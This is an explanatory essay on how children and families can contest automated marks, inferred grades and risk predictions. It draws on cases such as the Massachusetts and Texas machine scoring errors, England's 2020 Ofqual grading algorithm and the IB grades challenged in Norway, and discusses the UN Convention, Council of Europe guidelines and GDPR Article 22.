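# Contesting automated judgments of children's abilities

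## How software judges children, and what it means to contest the result

Schools, exam boards and education ministries use software to mark pupils' written answers, adjust exam grades and estimate which children will fall behind. Some of these judgments are wrong, and the law in Europe and the United States gives children and parents uneven ways to correct them. In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that software had given a pupil's state test essay zero out of seven, and a district official rescored it at six. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the correction involved the teacher, a principal, the district, the state education department and its testing contractor.

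### Three kinds of judgment

An automated judgment is a mark, grade, prediction or ranking of a child's ability that software produces, even if a person later approves it. The three main kinds differ in what a family would need to prove one wrong.

The most familiar automated judgment is a score for work the child has done, such as the mark a program gives a ten-year-old's essay. Texas has marked most of the written answers in its annual state tests, known as STAAR, this way since December 2023. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026), software marks every English-language essay first, and people then check about a quarter of them. The software also sends human scorers any answer that falls between two scores or contains unfamiliar language. Because the essay still exists, anyone who doubts the mark can read it again. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests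 from Texas schools triple in one year* that thousands of Texas reading results improved after people reread the essays.

Software can also infer a grade from other pupils' results. Suppose an emergency cancels the exams, and a school ranks its 30 chemistry pupils from strongest to weakest. One in ten pupils there got the top grade in earlier years, so the exam authority's program gives it to the top three. The girl in fourth place gets the grade below, however much chemistry she knows, because the program uses only her rank and the school's past results. England's exam regulator did something close to this in 2020. A pupil who disputes an inferred grade has no exam script to send back for re-marking, and nobody can establish what she would have scored.

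A prediction concerns what the child will do later. A program might combine a twelve-year-old's absences, marks and disciplinary record into a 70 per cent risk of leaving school without a diploma. Some experiments start much earlier. *Children's Data Protection in Education Systems* (Persson, 2019) describes one in which the Finnish city of Espoo and the company Tieto applied AI to health and social care data linked with early-years education. Predictions are the hardest judgments to refute. If the twelve-year-old finishes school, the score may still have been sound, since three in ten pupils with that score should finish. If her teachers gave her extra help because of the score, the help may be the reason she finished.

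An inferred grade is in one sense also a prediction, of how the pupil would have done in an exam she never sat. The practical difference is that the grade goes on her certificate as though she had earned it, while a risk score usually stays in a school's files and influences how adults treat her.

### What contestability is

Contestability is the practical ability to find out about a judgment, understand it, challenge it and have it changed. People can easily confuse it with four other things that a school or exam board might offer.

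Transparency helps people contest a judgment but doesn't guarantee that they can. An exam board can publish its formula in full and still refuse every appeal. Without some transparency, though, people have little basis for a challenge. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, warns in *Transparency and Accountability* that the opacity of AI can make its decisions difficult to contest. Where a system recommends a learning path for a child, the Council wants teachers and parents to be able to understand the reasoning, evaluate it and override it.

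Accuracy describes a system's results across many pupils, whereas contestability depends on whether one pupil who believes her own result is wrong can challenge it. An excellent marking engine is not contestable if pupils cannot appeal its marks, and even a careless teacher's marking is contestable if the teacher will reread any essay on request.

Consent is given before software judges a child, and in school it is seldom given freely. Under the Council of Europe's 2020 guidelines on pupils' data, *Children's Data Protection in an Education setting*, neither a child nor a parent can validly consent to an outside company handling that data if they cannot refuse without disadvantage. A parent who does freely agree to machine marking has agreed to the method and may still dispute the mark.

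The right to correct data is narrower. It lets a family fix a wrong date of birth or an absence that never happened, but a judgment can be wrong even when every input is right. This happened in Boston, with ordinary arithmetic and no AI. The Dorchester Reporter described in *BPS* how the city's school system calculated grade averages that were too low for 152 applicants to its three selective exam schools over two years. Most of them attended schools outside the district that use A–F grades. The school system made the mistake when it converted those grades to numbers on Boston's scale, so an applicant could have checked every letter on her school record and found nothing to correct.

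### The steps, and how one failure empties the rest

A child with a wrong result has to get through five steps before it changes: notice, explanation, standing to challenge, review and remedy.

Notice means learning that a judgment exists and having some reason to doubt it. In Boston, the error was discovered because one student's tutor telephoned the school system. In an earlier case, Education Week (2003) reported that a statistician at Tennessee's education department saw in 1999 that two out of every three scores in the state had fallen on the TerraNova test. The testing company, CTB/McGraw-Hill, eventually found a programming error that had made low percentile rankings too low and high ones too high. About 250,000 students in six states had incorrect scores. A child with a low ranking could not tell whether the program was faulty or they had just done badly that day, because the error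 showed only in the combined results.

An explanation gives the child or parent a usable account of how the judgment was made, and its detail matters more than its length. Massachusetts marks essays in grades 3 to 5 on two scales, with up to four points for developing ideas and three for the conventions of English, according to the Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. With both scores rather than only the total, a parent can see whether the child lost marks for ideas or conventions and check that against the essay.

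Standing is the right to bring the challenge. A rule may give it to the pupil, to a parent, only to the school, or to nobody if the judgment does not count as a decision. Review means that a person with the information and authority to change the result looks at it again. Remedy is the change to the result and whatever follows from it, such as a new certificate, a reopened place, or the deletion of a risk flag.

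Each step can only help the children who got past the previous one. If 100 pupils have wrong results, and four in five of those who reach each step get past it, about 33 will have a corrected result after five steps. If only ten ever find out that something may be wrong, 90 wrong results will stand even when explanation, standing, review and remedy all work perfectly, and the success rate of appeals will be 100 per cent. The rate of successful appeals, whether high or low, is therefore on its own weak evidence of how many judgments were wrong.

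A correction can also come too late. Correcting a Boston applicant's grade average helps much less once the exam school has filled its places.

### Marking error, grade boundaries and averages

Marking error is the difference between the mark a piece of work received and the mark it deserved under the marking scheme. Nobody observes the deserved mark, so exam boards use a stand-in, such as a senior examiner's score or the average of several markers' scores. Machine marking also uses human scores as the stand-in. Texas trains its engines on 3,000 essays that people have scored, and its education agency pauses the scoring if an engine does not reproduce human scores closely enough, but an engine can pass that test and still repeat the human scorers' mistakes.

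Small errors matter most near a grade boundary, the score at which one grade or performance level becomes the next. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 60, and the marking process gives the deserved mark half the time, one mark too few a quarter of the time and one too many a quarter of the time, so the average error is zero. A pupil who deserves 75 will pass regardless. But if 40 pupils deserve 60 and another 40 deserve 59, on average ten of the first group will wrongly fail and ten of the second will wrongly pass. The pass rate is then correct, but twenty children have the wrong result, and only the ten who wrongly failed have reason to complain.

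David DeMatthews, who studies education policy at the University of Texas, made the same point about the Texas tests to The Austin Chronicle: "Even small scoring differences can have outsized consequences." They can decide whether a student passes and how the state rates a school.

Automated scoring errors can be systematic. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a trial in which researchers at the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o, a large language model, score essays without first showing it any graded examples. It rarely gave the top mark of 6, which might have lowered the scores of many Asian American students who had received a 6 from human raters. An older ETS engine had given Asian students higher marks than human raters did. A check on the overall average can miss both faults if errors elsewhere balance them. The researchers deliberately kept the GPT-4o trial basic, and a few sample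 essays or a different instruction might have reduced the gap.

The inferred chemistry grades show the same problem most clearly. Three top grades may be the right number for that school but go to the wrong pupils. An exam authority can therefore be correct that its results are right on average, while a pupil is correct that her own grade is wrong. A national average is the right evidence for deciding whether to use a system at all, but it is almost no help in deciding an individual appeal.

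### Why children are a special case

Adults also receive wrong automated judgments, from sources such as lenders and employers. One difference for children is that other people usually act for them. A parent, teacher or school files a nine-year-old's appeal, if one of them notices the error and has the time. Their interests may also differ from the child's. Texas rates schools partly on STAAR results and has taken over districts with low scores, so a district has more reason to request a rescore when a few points would raise a school's rating than when they would help only one pupil.

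School is also compulsory. An adult who dislikes a bank's software can try another bank, but a pupil generally cannot decline the state test or choose which company marks it. The usual defence of a harsh automated system, that the customer accepted it, is therefore weak in schools.

Delay also matters more for children. Persson, writing about trials of classroom technology, observes that three years may be a short period for a developer but more than a quarter of a child's compulsory schooling. Admissions schedules are even tighter, and an appeal that takes a term can end after the choice it was meant to affect has been made.

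The remaining difference is that early labels may narrow a child's later opportunities. The 5Rights Foundation, in *An international perspective on data protection for children's education data*, warns of profiles that children can hardly challenge and that may follow them through education and work. The evidence for this is thinner than for the other three differences. The foundation's essay describes the long-term effects of such technology as neither clear nor foreseeable, and a flag that brings a struggling reader extra lessons could widen her chances. The reason for caution is that the harm would be hard to undo if it occurred.

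### What international standards ask for

The main statement of children's rights is the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. UNICEF's *Convention on the Rights of the Child text* describes it as the most widely ratified human rights treaty. Four of its ideas are relevant to automated judgments.

- Under Article 3, the best interests of the child must be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children.
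- Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, with due weight for age and maturity. They must have the chance to be heard in administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative.
- Article 5 ties parents' guidance to the child's evolving capacities, so that a 16-year-old should have more say over an appeal than a seven-year-old.
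- Articles 28 and 29 cover education. States must make higher education accessible on the basis of capacity, and schooling should develop each child's abilities to their fullest potential.

A wrong grade clearly affects the last of these, because it misstates the capacity on which admission depends. Article 3 is harder to apply. It makes the child's best interests "a" primary consideration, which leaves room for others. Exam authorities have a serious one, because raising one pupil's grade may reduce the value of another's when both compete for the same place. The article does not settle whose best interests count when children's interests conflict. Article 12 is more useful here, since a pupil can be heard without any promise that the grade will change.

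The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the treaty it monitors to technology in *General comment No. 25* (2021), after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. The committee recognises that discrimination can arise when automated decisions rest on biased or partial data about a child. It says complaint mechanisms should be free, confidential, responsive and child-friendly, and states should allow collective complaints, which would suit an error like the one in 1999 that no family could detect on its own. Remedies should be swift and may include correction and compensation. The committee also wants states to ensure that automated systems do not limit children's "opportunities or development". A narrow reading of that sentence is more plausible than a literal one, because it appears in a passage on freedom of thought and on software that infers a child's inner state. Read literally,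 it would rule out any machine-marked exam, since every grade limits some opportunities.

The Council of Europe's 2020 guidelines come closer to the classroom. They cover most of the five steps:

- **Notice:** schools should inform the child as well as the parents, and before they collect the data.
- **Explanation:** the reasoning behind automated processing should be readily available when someone applies its results to a pupil.
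- **Standing:** parents should be able to exercise the child's rights where the child does not object, and states may let organisations complain without waiting for a family to ask them.
- **Remedy:** complaints mechanisms should be independent and effective, and children should have easy access to the courts.

The guidelines are weakest on review. They repeat a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having one's views considered, in wording close to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The word "solely" leaves open what happens when a teacher or official approves the software's answer. The guidelines are much stricter on predictions. They call on states to ban the profiling of children by law, with exceptions only for the child's best interests or an overriding public interest, and on schools not to routinely profile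 attainment to measure the performance of teachers or schools. Many education systems use test results this way, so governments would have to change a good deal to comply.

None of these texts requires an exam board to re-mark a paper. The Convention binds the states that ratified it, and the United States has signed but never ratified it, so pupils there have to rely on federal and state law. The committee's general comments and the Council's guidelines are authoritative advice, which courts and regulators may use to interpret binding law.

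The committee has since addressed remedies directly in its *Draft general comment No. 27* (2025), which opens by describing the millions of children whose rights are violated every day without proper access to any remedy, and lists denial of access to education among the wrongs. The Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland, in a response to the draft (2025), drew on children's experience of making complaints in schools and welcomed the recognition that a remedy must be just and timely. The committee had adopted the comment by October 2026, when the National Human Rights Commission of Lebanon welcomed it in *NHRC welcomes adoption of General Comment No. 27* (2026).

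## Grades inferred from other pupils: the exam algorithms of 2020

In March 2020 the British government closed England's schools to most children because of COVID-19 and cancelled the summer's exams. Pupils still needed results, because entry to sixth forms and colleges depends on GCSEs, taken at 16, and most university admissions depend on A levels, usually taken at 18. The education secretary directed Ofqual, which regulates England's exam boards, to have grades issued with a spread similar to that of earlier years.

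Ofqual withheld the details of its method until 13 August, the day A level pupils received their grades. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), then gave every formula and a worked example, so an outsider can trace how an individual pupil got their grade.

### How the model turned a ranking into a grade

Schools sent the exam boards two judgments about each pupil in each subject. The first, called a centre assessment grade in England, was the teachers' estimate of the grade the pupil would most likely have got in the exam. The second was the pupil's place in a rank order, without ties, of everyone taking the subject at the school. Ofqual told schools not to disclose either judgment before results day, so that parents could not put pressure on teachers.

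Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the estimates, citing research showing that people compare two pupils more reliably than they measure one pupil against an abstract standard. In earlier studies, about a third of teachers' estimates had been too high, half had been right and a sixth too low. The estimates still correlated fairly strongly with real grades (between 0.76 and 0.85), which is possible because a teacher who places every pupil one grade too high can still rank them correctly.

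The boards then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive. This was the standardisation, the statistical adjustment meant to make grades comparable between schools. For each school, subject and grade the formula was:

P = C + r(q − p)

Every share in it counts the pupils who reached that grade or a higher one.

- C is the share of the school's own pupils who reached the grade in recent years: three years for A levels, one or two for most GCSEs.
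- q is the share of this year's pupils who would be expected to reach it, given their earlier results and how pupils with similar results had done nationally. The earlier results were GCSEs for A level pupils and tests taken at 11 for GCSE pupils.
- p is the same expected share for the school's past pupils.
- r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results the boards could trace. They used the lower of the figures for past and present pupils.
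- P is the share of this year's pupils who should get the grade.

To find q and p, the boards sorted pupils into ten bands by earlier results. In Ofqual's illustration, 79 per cent of the top band got an A or better in the subject, against 7 per cent of the fifth band. The difference between q and p shows only whether this year's group looks stronger than earlier groups. If a school's pupils regularly do better than their earlier results would suggest, that advantage stays in C.

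A pupil's own earlier results did not affect her place in the ranking. Ofqual considered letting individual predictions override the teachers' ranking, but rejected the idea because such predictions were too unreliable and because it might be "akin to profiling", the automated evaluation of a person from data about them.

### A class of 20

Suppose six of the 60 pupils who took A level physics at a school over the previous three years got an A*, the top grade, so C is 10 per cent. This year's 20 pupils have better GCSE results than the earlier pupils, and the national pattern gives expected A* shares of 12 per cent for this year's pupils (q) and 8 per cent for the earlier ones (p). The boards can trace earlier results for three-quarters of the pupils, so r is 0.75. The adjustment is r times the difference between q and p, or 3 percentage points, which makes P 13 per cent.

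Thirteen per cent of 20 is 2.6 pupils. The boards matched the share as closely as they could with whole pupils, so the top three in the ranking (15 per cent) get an A*, rather than the top two (10 per cent). The teacher's estimated grades are not used. If she estimated six A*s, three of those pupils drop a grade, and if she estimated only one, two pupils move up.

The third-ranked pupil could still lose her A*, however. To bring the national totals into line, the boards also gave each pupil an artificial mark showing how securely she held her grade. The scale had 100 marks per grade, with the A* provisionally starting at 600. In the physics class, the top three pupils get about 681, 642 and 604. The third barely qualifies, because the boards place her 12.5 per cent of the way down the class and the A* share ends at 13 per cent. If they had to raise the national boundary from 600 to 605, she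 would get an A, for a reason unconnected with her or her school.

The same arithmetic also determines grades at the bottom of the class. In Ofqual's own example of 35 pupils, the one ranked last receives an ungraded result because a few earlier pupils at the school had failed.

### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to the grades of a class of four, so Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates where numbers were very small. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total past entry, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. Below 5, pupils received their teacher-estimated grades. Above 15, the formula alone set the school's allocation of grades. In between, exam boards blended the two. A school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years had a harmonic mean of 12, so the estimates counted for 30 per cent and the formula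 for 70.

The physics class, with 20 pupils and 60 predecessors, has a harmonic mean of 30 and gets no such relief. Pupils at a school with no past results in the subject received their teachers' grades unchanged.

Because teachers' estimates were generous on average, this rule raised grades in subjects that few pupils take. About 70 per cent of the schools entering pupils for German fell below the lower threshold, against 9 per cent in mathematics. The share of pupils getting an A or better rose by 13.3 percentage points in German and by 0.8 in mathematics. Some pupils' results also looked odd, because they got a higher grade in further mathematics than in mathematics. Further mathematics is a harder course that pupils take on top of mathematics, usually in small classes. Among pupils who took both, the share who did better in further mathematics rose from 0.2 per cent in 2019 to 3.1 per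 cent in 2020.

Ofqual could have offset this generosity by lowering the grades of pupils in larger classes, but it accepted some grade inflation instead to avoid disadvantaging them.

### What happened to the grades

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of A level teacher estimates, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Across 718,276 entries, it lowered about 281,000 grades, some 25,000 of them by two grades or more. The national share of grades at A or above still rose, from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 27.6 per cent. Unadjusted estimates would have taken it to 37.7 per cent.

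The gains differed by type of school, as the figures in Ofqual's interim report for schools with entries in all three years from 2018 show:

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 (%) | A or above, 2020 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Other | 24.4 | 28.0 | +3.6 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
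| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

The small-class rule probably explains much of this, since private schools tend to teach small groups and colleges large ones. Private schools gained more than twice as many percentage points as comprehensives, but in both groups the number of top grades grew by about a tenth. Colleges gained least, with growth of between 1 and 2 per cent.

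Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. It found that the gaps between groups of pupils had changed about as much as they had between 2018 and 2019. In A level mathematics, for example, pupils from the most deprived areas were 0.05 of a grade behind pupils from the least deprived areas with similar earlier results, compared with 0.09 in 2019. In *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, the law scholar Cyndecka saw clear signs of bias, because the model marked down pupils in state schools and deprived areas much more than others.

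These claims can both be true because they use different baselines. Ofqual compares final grades with earlier exam results, while Cyndecka compares them with teachers' estimates. If teachers in poorer areas were more generous, or had noticed real improvement, the model would lower their pupils' estimated grades by more while leaving the existing gap between rich and poor areas unchanged. Pupils whose schools had improved could therefore lose out even though the gap had not widened.

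### How accurate the model was

Ofqual tested 11 versions of its algorithm by predicting 2019 grades from earlier years and comparing them with the real grades. The standard version, which it chose, predicted the exact grade for 68 per cent of pupils in A level history, 65 per cent in biology, 50 per cent in French, 42 per cent in German and 27 per cent in Italian. In schools with at least ten entries, it was within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. A version that gave less weight to a school's past results when it had few past entries was slightly more accurate in all four A level subjects in which Ofqual compared the two (66.4 against 65.7 per cent in biology, for instance). Ofqual preferred the standard version because its errors were less closely related to the backgrounds of a school's pupils.

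The test had a large advantage over the 2020 grading because it ranked the 2019 pupils by the marks they had actually scored, whereas in 2020 the boards had only teachers' rankings. Wherever a teacher misjudged the order, accuracy must have been lower than in the test. Ofqual did note a bias in the other direction, since the test left out the special treatment of small classes, where the formula was least accurate.

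Ofqual also pointed out that ordinary marking is imperfect, and that the model was about as likely to give the right grade as an ordinary examiner was to agree with a senior one. In a normal year, however, a pupil who doubts her mark can have someone look at her script again.

### What could be appealed

Ofqual decided in May 2020 that schools could appeal if a board had used the wrong data or made an administrative mistake, but not against the model itself. In *A-Levels 2020*, a commentary for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Cuthbert (2020) objected that this protected the process and ignored the outcome, because a board could defeat an appeal by showing that it had followed its own flawed rules correctly.

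The final rules of 6 August went a little further. *Exams 2020* (Whittaker, 2020) reported that a school could now appeal if its past results were not a "reliable basis" for predicting those of 2020. Ofqual's examples included a single-sex school that had become mixed, a significant change of leadership, and a fire or flood. A school could also appeal if it had expected a very different pattern of grades, for instance because it had an unusually able pupil who fell outside its recent range.

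Pupils could not appeal themselves. They could ask their school whether it had made an administrative error in their estimated grade or rank, and the school could appeal for them if it agreed. Ofqual said this was because the problem would usually be visible only in data for the whole school. A pupil who suspected discrimination could complain to the school and then to the exam board, but Ofqual classed this as an allegation of malpractice rather than an appeal.

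Timing limited these routes further. A pupil could formally request her estimated grade and perhaps her rank, but the school had a month to reply, and Cuthbert pointed out that selective universities may settle admissions within days of the results. Schools might also withhold a rank if it would reveal something about a classmate. Ofqual's remaining remedy was an autumn exam, which meant a gap year for most university applicants.

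### Whether a pupil could have proved her grade wrong

Nothing could later confirm or refute a grade, because there was no exam result to compare it with. Ofqual admitted this, saying "We will never know" about pupils who thought they would have done better.

The pupil ranked fourth in the physics class received an A, though her teacher had estimated an A*. The estimate is weak evidence, because the model was meant to correct such estimates and about four in ten pupils could make the same complaint. A mock exam is better evidence, since it is her own work and someone else can re-mark it. But the rules of 6 August gave no ground of appeal on which she could use it, and because schools set and mark mocks to different standards, the re-marking would have had to be done outside the school. She might also argue that she should have been ranked third, but she would need evidence about the girl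 above her, and the rules let the school correct a slip in the ranking but not a misjudgment.

A pupil's case is strongest when the formula rules a grade out. Suppose no pupil at the school has had an A* in three years, so C is zero, and that q is 4 per cent, p is 2 per cent and r is again 0.75. P is then 1.5 per cent. The boards treat the top pupil in a class of 20 as standing 2.5 per cent of the way down the ranking, so nobody gets an A* if the share is below 2.5 per cent. Unless the national adjustment raises her grade, even the best physicist the school has ever had gets an A at most. Anyone with the formula and the school's data can demonstrate this, and the August rules covered this kind of case.

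Only a pupil's school could appeal on the ground that its past results were a bad guide to her grade, and winning the appeal would not show what she would have scored. The typical pupil whom the model misgraded, in the middle of a class that resembled earlier classes, had no ground for appeal at all. An autumn exam could not establish what a pupil would have scored in the summer either, because a good result in October would reflect what she knew by then, after months without teaching or a summer of private tuition.

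A pupil could therefore sometimes prove that the method did not suit her case, but she could never prove what her grade should have been. An appeal that requires her to prove this is bound to fail. An appeal panel can instead judge what grade her existing work supports.

### The reversal and what came after

On 17 August, four days after the A level results and amid protests and threats of court action, the government and Ofqual abandoned the standardised grades. Each pupil received the higher of the teacher-estimated grade and the standardised one. The change also covered the GCSE results due on 20 August.

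This reversed every downgrade without anyone examining individual cases. It helped pupils whose teachers had been too generous as much as those whose grades the model had wrongly lowered. It did nothing for pupils whose teachers had underestimated them, unless the model had raised their grade, and they still could not appeal against their teachers' judgment.

Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, used Ofqual's data to compare the teachers' grades with the exam results of 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average at both GCSE and A level. The researchers found no substantial bias. Boys' usual small lead at A level narrowed, private schools gained slightly more than others, and small classes did marginally better. Pupil and school characteristics together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation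 in A level grades. The researchers cite earlier Ofqual research that found grading was much more generous in some subjects than in others, so the order of subjects by difficulty changed more than it normally does.

The absence of bias here means that the pattern of grades resembled that of earlier years. It does not show that individual grades were right, and Stratton and colleagues say they had no real level of achievement to compare them with. They also found that earlier results predicted grades slightly better in 2020 than in exam years. Teachers may have filtered out luck, such as a question that happened to suit a pupil. They may also have relied too heavily on pupils' records, so that those who would have done better than expected lost out. In a related Ofqual study, teachers said that boys were more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, and that teachers could not legitimately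 count this in a grade.

### The International Baccalaureate and Norway

The International Baccalaureate (IB), a diploma run from Switzerland and taught in some 150 countries, also cancelled its exams. More than 170,000 pupils received results in July 2020, and thousands of them got grades well below their teachers' predictions. The IB's model used the pupil's coursework, the teacher's predicted grade and a "school context" factor. The IB derived this factor from the school's past prediction data and applied it equally to all pupils in the school taking the same subject at the same level.

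The IB differed from Ofqual in two ways that matter to a pupil with a complaint. It used the pupil's own work, which could be reviewed. It was also much less open about its method, and Cyndecka complained that it had not explained how it weighted the three parts.

Norway's data protection authority asked the IB for an explanation, then gave notice that it would order the organisation to correct personal data that were incorrect and unfairly processed. Norway is outside the EU but applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers foreign organisations that offer services to people in Europe. Article 5 of the regulation requires personal data to be accurate and fairly processed.

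Cyndecka set out how the principles of fairness and accuracy might apply to the IB's grades. On fairness, she argued that the IB had judged pupils partly by other people's results, which they had no reason to expect. On accuracy, she cited the Nowak case, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments as personal data, and argued that the principle therefore covers assessments of pupils' work. In her view, the school factor could produce biased results and so harm a pupil's education and career. She also held that using the model counted as profiling even though teachers had supplied some of the inputs. Whether such grades count as decisions taken solely by a machine is a separate legal question.

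The fairness argument is easier to accept than the accuracy argument, which depends on whether accuracy is measured across all the grades or owed to each pupil. Suppose a school's predictions have been one grade too high for six pupils in ten and right for the other four. Lowering every grade by one would correct six grades and make the other four wrong. The IB's adjustment may therefore improve accuracy across the whole set, but if accuracy is owed to each pupil, those four have a claim. The regulation's wording favours the pupil-by-pupil reading because it protects data about identifiable people. The four would still need some way to show that their predictions were right, which coursework could have helped them do.

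The notice announced an order the authority intended to make, so it carries less weight than a final decision or a court judgment. By the time Cyndecka wrote, the IB had apparently offered a concession similar to England's.

### Scotland and Ireland

The first dispute was in Scotland, where the exam authority issued results to about 138,000 pupils on 4 August after lowering some 125,000 grades, around a quarter of the total. The first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, defended the results by pointing to the appeals process, which was free and allowed a school to submit evidence of what a pupil had achieved. Scotland's appeal rules were much better than England's, but they were hardly tested, because on 11 August the Scottish government withdrew the reductions and restored the teachers' estimates.

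Unlike England, Ireland left schools' past results out of its standardisation, a change the government made shortly before the Leaving Certificate results came out in September. A pupil at Belvedere College, a fee-paying Dublin school with a strong record, argued in court that the change had unfairly lowered his marks. The High Court rejected his case in March 2021. English pupils had complained that their schools' history did count, so under either approach some pupils could say, with some reason, that the other would have treated them properly.

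### A pupil's own work and her school's record

Critics of the 2020 models held that a grade must rest on the child's own work. Cuthbert wrote that pupils had received the grades their school deserved based on earlier pupils' achievements, and that for the first time they were competing with classmates for a limited supply of grades. Ofqual took the risk of such competition seriously in one case, that of private candidates, who study elsewhere and enter through a school. Schools might rank these candidates low to protect their own pupils, so Ofqual removed the private candidates from the calculation and returned them to the ranking afterwards.

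Taken literally, the critics' principle would also rule out ordinary exams. In a normal year, the boards use national predictions based on pupils' earlier results to help set grade boundaries, but a pupil's own script determines which side of a boundary she falls on. In 2020, grades depended almost entirely on group evidence, which came from one school's recent classes rather than the whole country. These samples are small, and Cuthbert cites Ofqual data showing that, even with 20 or more pupils, the share of A grades in one subject at one school typically varies by 12 to 14 percentage points from year to year, or two to three pupils in a class of 20.

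The defenders' best reply is that teachers' grades were unfair to pupils whose teachers were more cautious than those at other schools. Teachers had no chance to agree on a common standard in the spring of 2020, and almost all of those Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual found that awarding estimated grades in GCSE English in 2011 would have given a C to about 40,000 more pupils. If two equally good pupils want the same university place, and a cautious teacher gives one a B while a hopeful teacher gives the other an A, the pupil with the A gets it. The pupil with the B cannot contest this, because she has no way of learning that the other school was generous. Dropping the model therefore left unfairness between individuals, some of it now hidden from the pupils who lost out.

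This reply is a good reason to adjust grades before they are issued, but it does not justify refusing to look at a pupil's work afterwards. Ofqual itself set the formula aside for small classes because no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a very small group, and the same problem applies to a single pupil. Ofqual would answer that the teacher's ranking supplied the individual evidence, but this would be more convincing if pupils had been able to challenge the ranking.

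If every school had reinstated its own estimates on appeal, 37.7 per cent of grades would have been top grades, the result Ofqual was trying to avoid. Appeals based on the pupil's own work, re-marked outside her school, could have avoided this, but there might have been too many to handle. Even if only one in ten of the lowered A level grades had led to an appeal, the boards would have had about 28,000 to decide in the few weeks before universities filled their places, and the work would first have had to be found and collected.

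A recent reform had also left England with less externally marked work. Before it, many A level pupils sat exams that counted towards the final grade a year before they finished. Summer 2020 would have been the first in which all exams in every subject came at the end of the course, so when the government cancelled them, most pupils had no externally marked work in their subjects. Some had finished coursework, but the exam boards had not checked schools' marking of it.

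## When a judgment counts as automated

Europe's strongest data protection rights apply only when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone. Any organisation that handles a pupil's data must use it fairly, keep it accurate and show it to her on request, however it marked her work. When a decision meets that condition, she can also put her side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in.

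Suppose a program wrongly fails two pupils at different schools. One school puts the program's grades straight on the certificate, while at the other a teacher clicks "approve" beneath a list of 30. The first pupil can use the extra rights that apply to automated judgments, but the second may have only the appeal that her school or exam board chooses to offer. This distinction gives schools a reason to put a person between the software and the pupil. That helps the pupil if the person checks the grade, but if the person only clicks "approve", she loses the extra rights without getting a real review.

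### Article 22, clause by clause

Under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, people can refuse to have a decision about them rest "solely" on automated processing, which includes profiling, if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

A grade on a certificate is a decision in the ordinary sense because it settles what the pupil has officially achieved, whereas a homework mark that a teacher later weighs with twenty others only contributes to a decision.

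A judgment can count as "solely" automated even if a person was involved. In joint guidance from 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities warned organisations against fabricating human involvement. For the involvement to count, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider the relevant data, and the check must be more than a token gesture.

The same guidance gives university admissions as an example of a significant effect. An A level grade that a university has made a condition of entry clearly has such an effect, while a weekly spelling score does not. A primary school test is harder to classify because it may have no significant effect on the child if the state uses it only to rate her school, but it does if the school uses it to make her repeat a year.

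The second paragraph allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. Pupils at state schools rarely have one, but a teenager who pays a company for an English-language test does.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly agreed, which the Council of Europe's guidelines treat as seldom a free choice in school.

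A ministry that wants software alone to grade national exams will therefore usually need legislation. For decisions based on contract or consent, the third paragraph requires at least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest the decision. It sets no minimum for decisions authorised by law, so a pupil in a state school depends on the safeguards her legislature has chosen.

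Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation that took a solely automated decision under legal authority had to tell the person in writing, who then had a month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. If this had applied to the 2020 grades, pupils could have asked the exam boards directly, whereas Ofqual's rules let only schools appeal.

The fourth paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Using a pupil's dyslexia diagnosis to decide her grade automatically would require her explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, as well as safeguards. One of the regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation, states that such decisions should not concern a child.

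### Ofqual's claim that people were involved

In 2020, Ofqual maintained that its grading model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board officers took part in deciding the grades. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported this position on 14 August, the day after A level results came out, but did not rule on it. The GDPR still applied in the UK at the time.

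The claim has some merit. The model never changed a teacher's ranking of her pupils, so when two classmates got different grades, her judgment had determined which of them did better. Pupils in the smallest classes received the grades their teacher had estimated, so a person had decided those grades.

The claim is much weaker for larger classes. The fourth-ranked pupil in the physics class got an A, although nobody had concluded that she deserved one. Her teacher had estimated an A*, and the exam board's staff had to apply the model rather than their own view of her work.

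Nearly every automated decision also involves human input at an earlier stage. A bank clerk may check a customer's payslip before a program refuses the loan, and nobody would call the refusal the clerk's decision. Ranking 20 pupils takes far more judgment than checking a payslip, as Ofqual could point out. But the 2018 guidance is about whether someone could change the decision, and the teacher did not know what grade her ranking would produce.

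No court settled the point, because the government withdrew the grades. In its case against the International Baccalaureate, Norway's data protection authority relied on the duties of fairness and accuracy. Those duties apply whether or not a person was involved, so it is often safer to base a complaint on them.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

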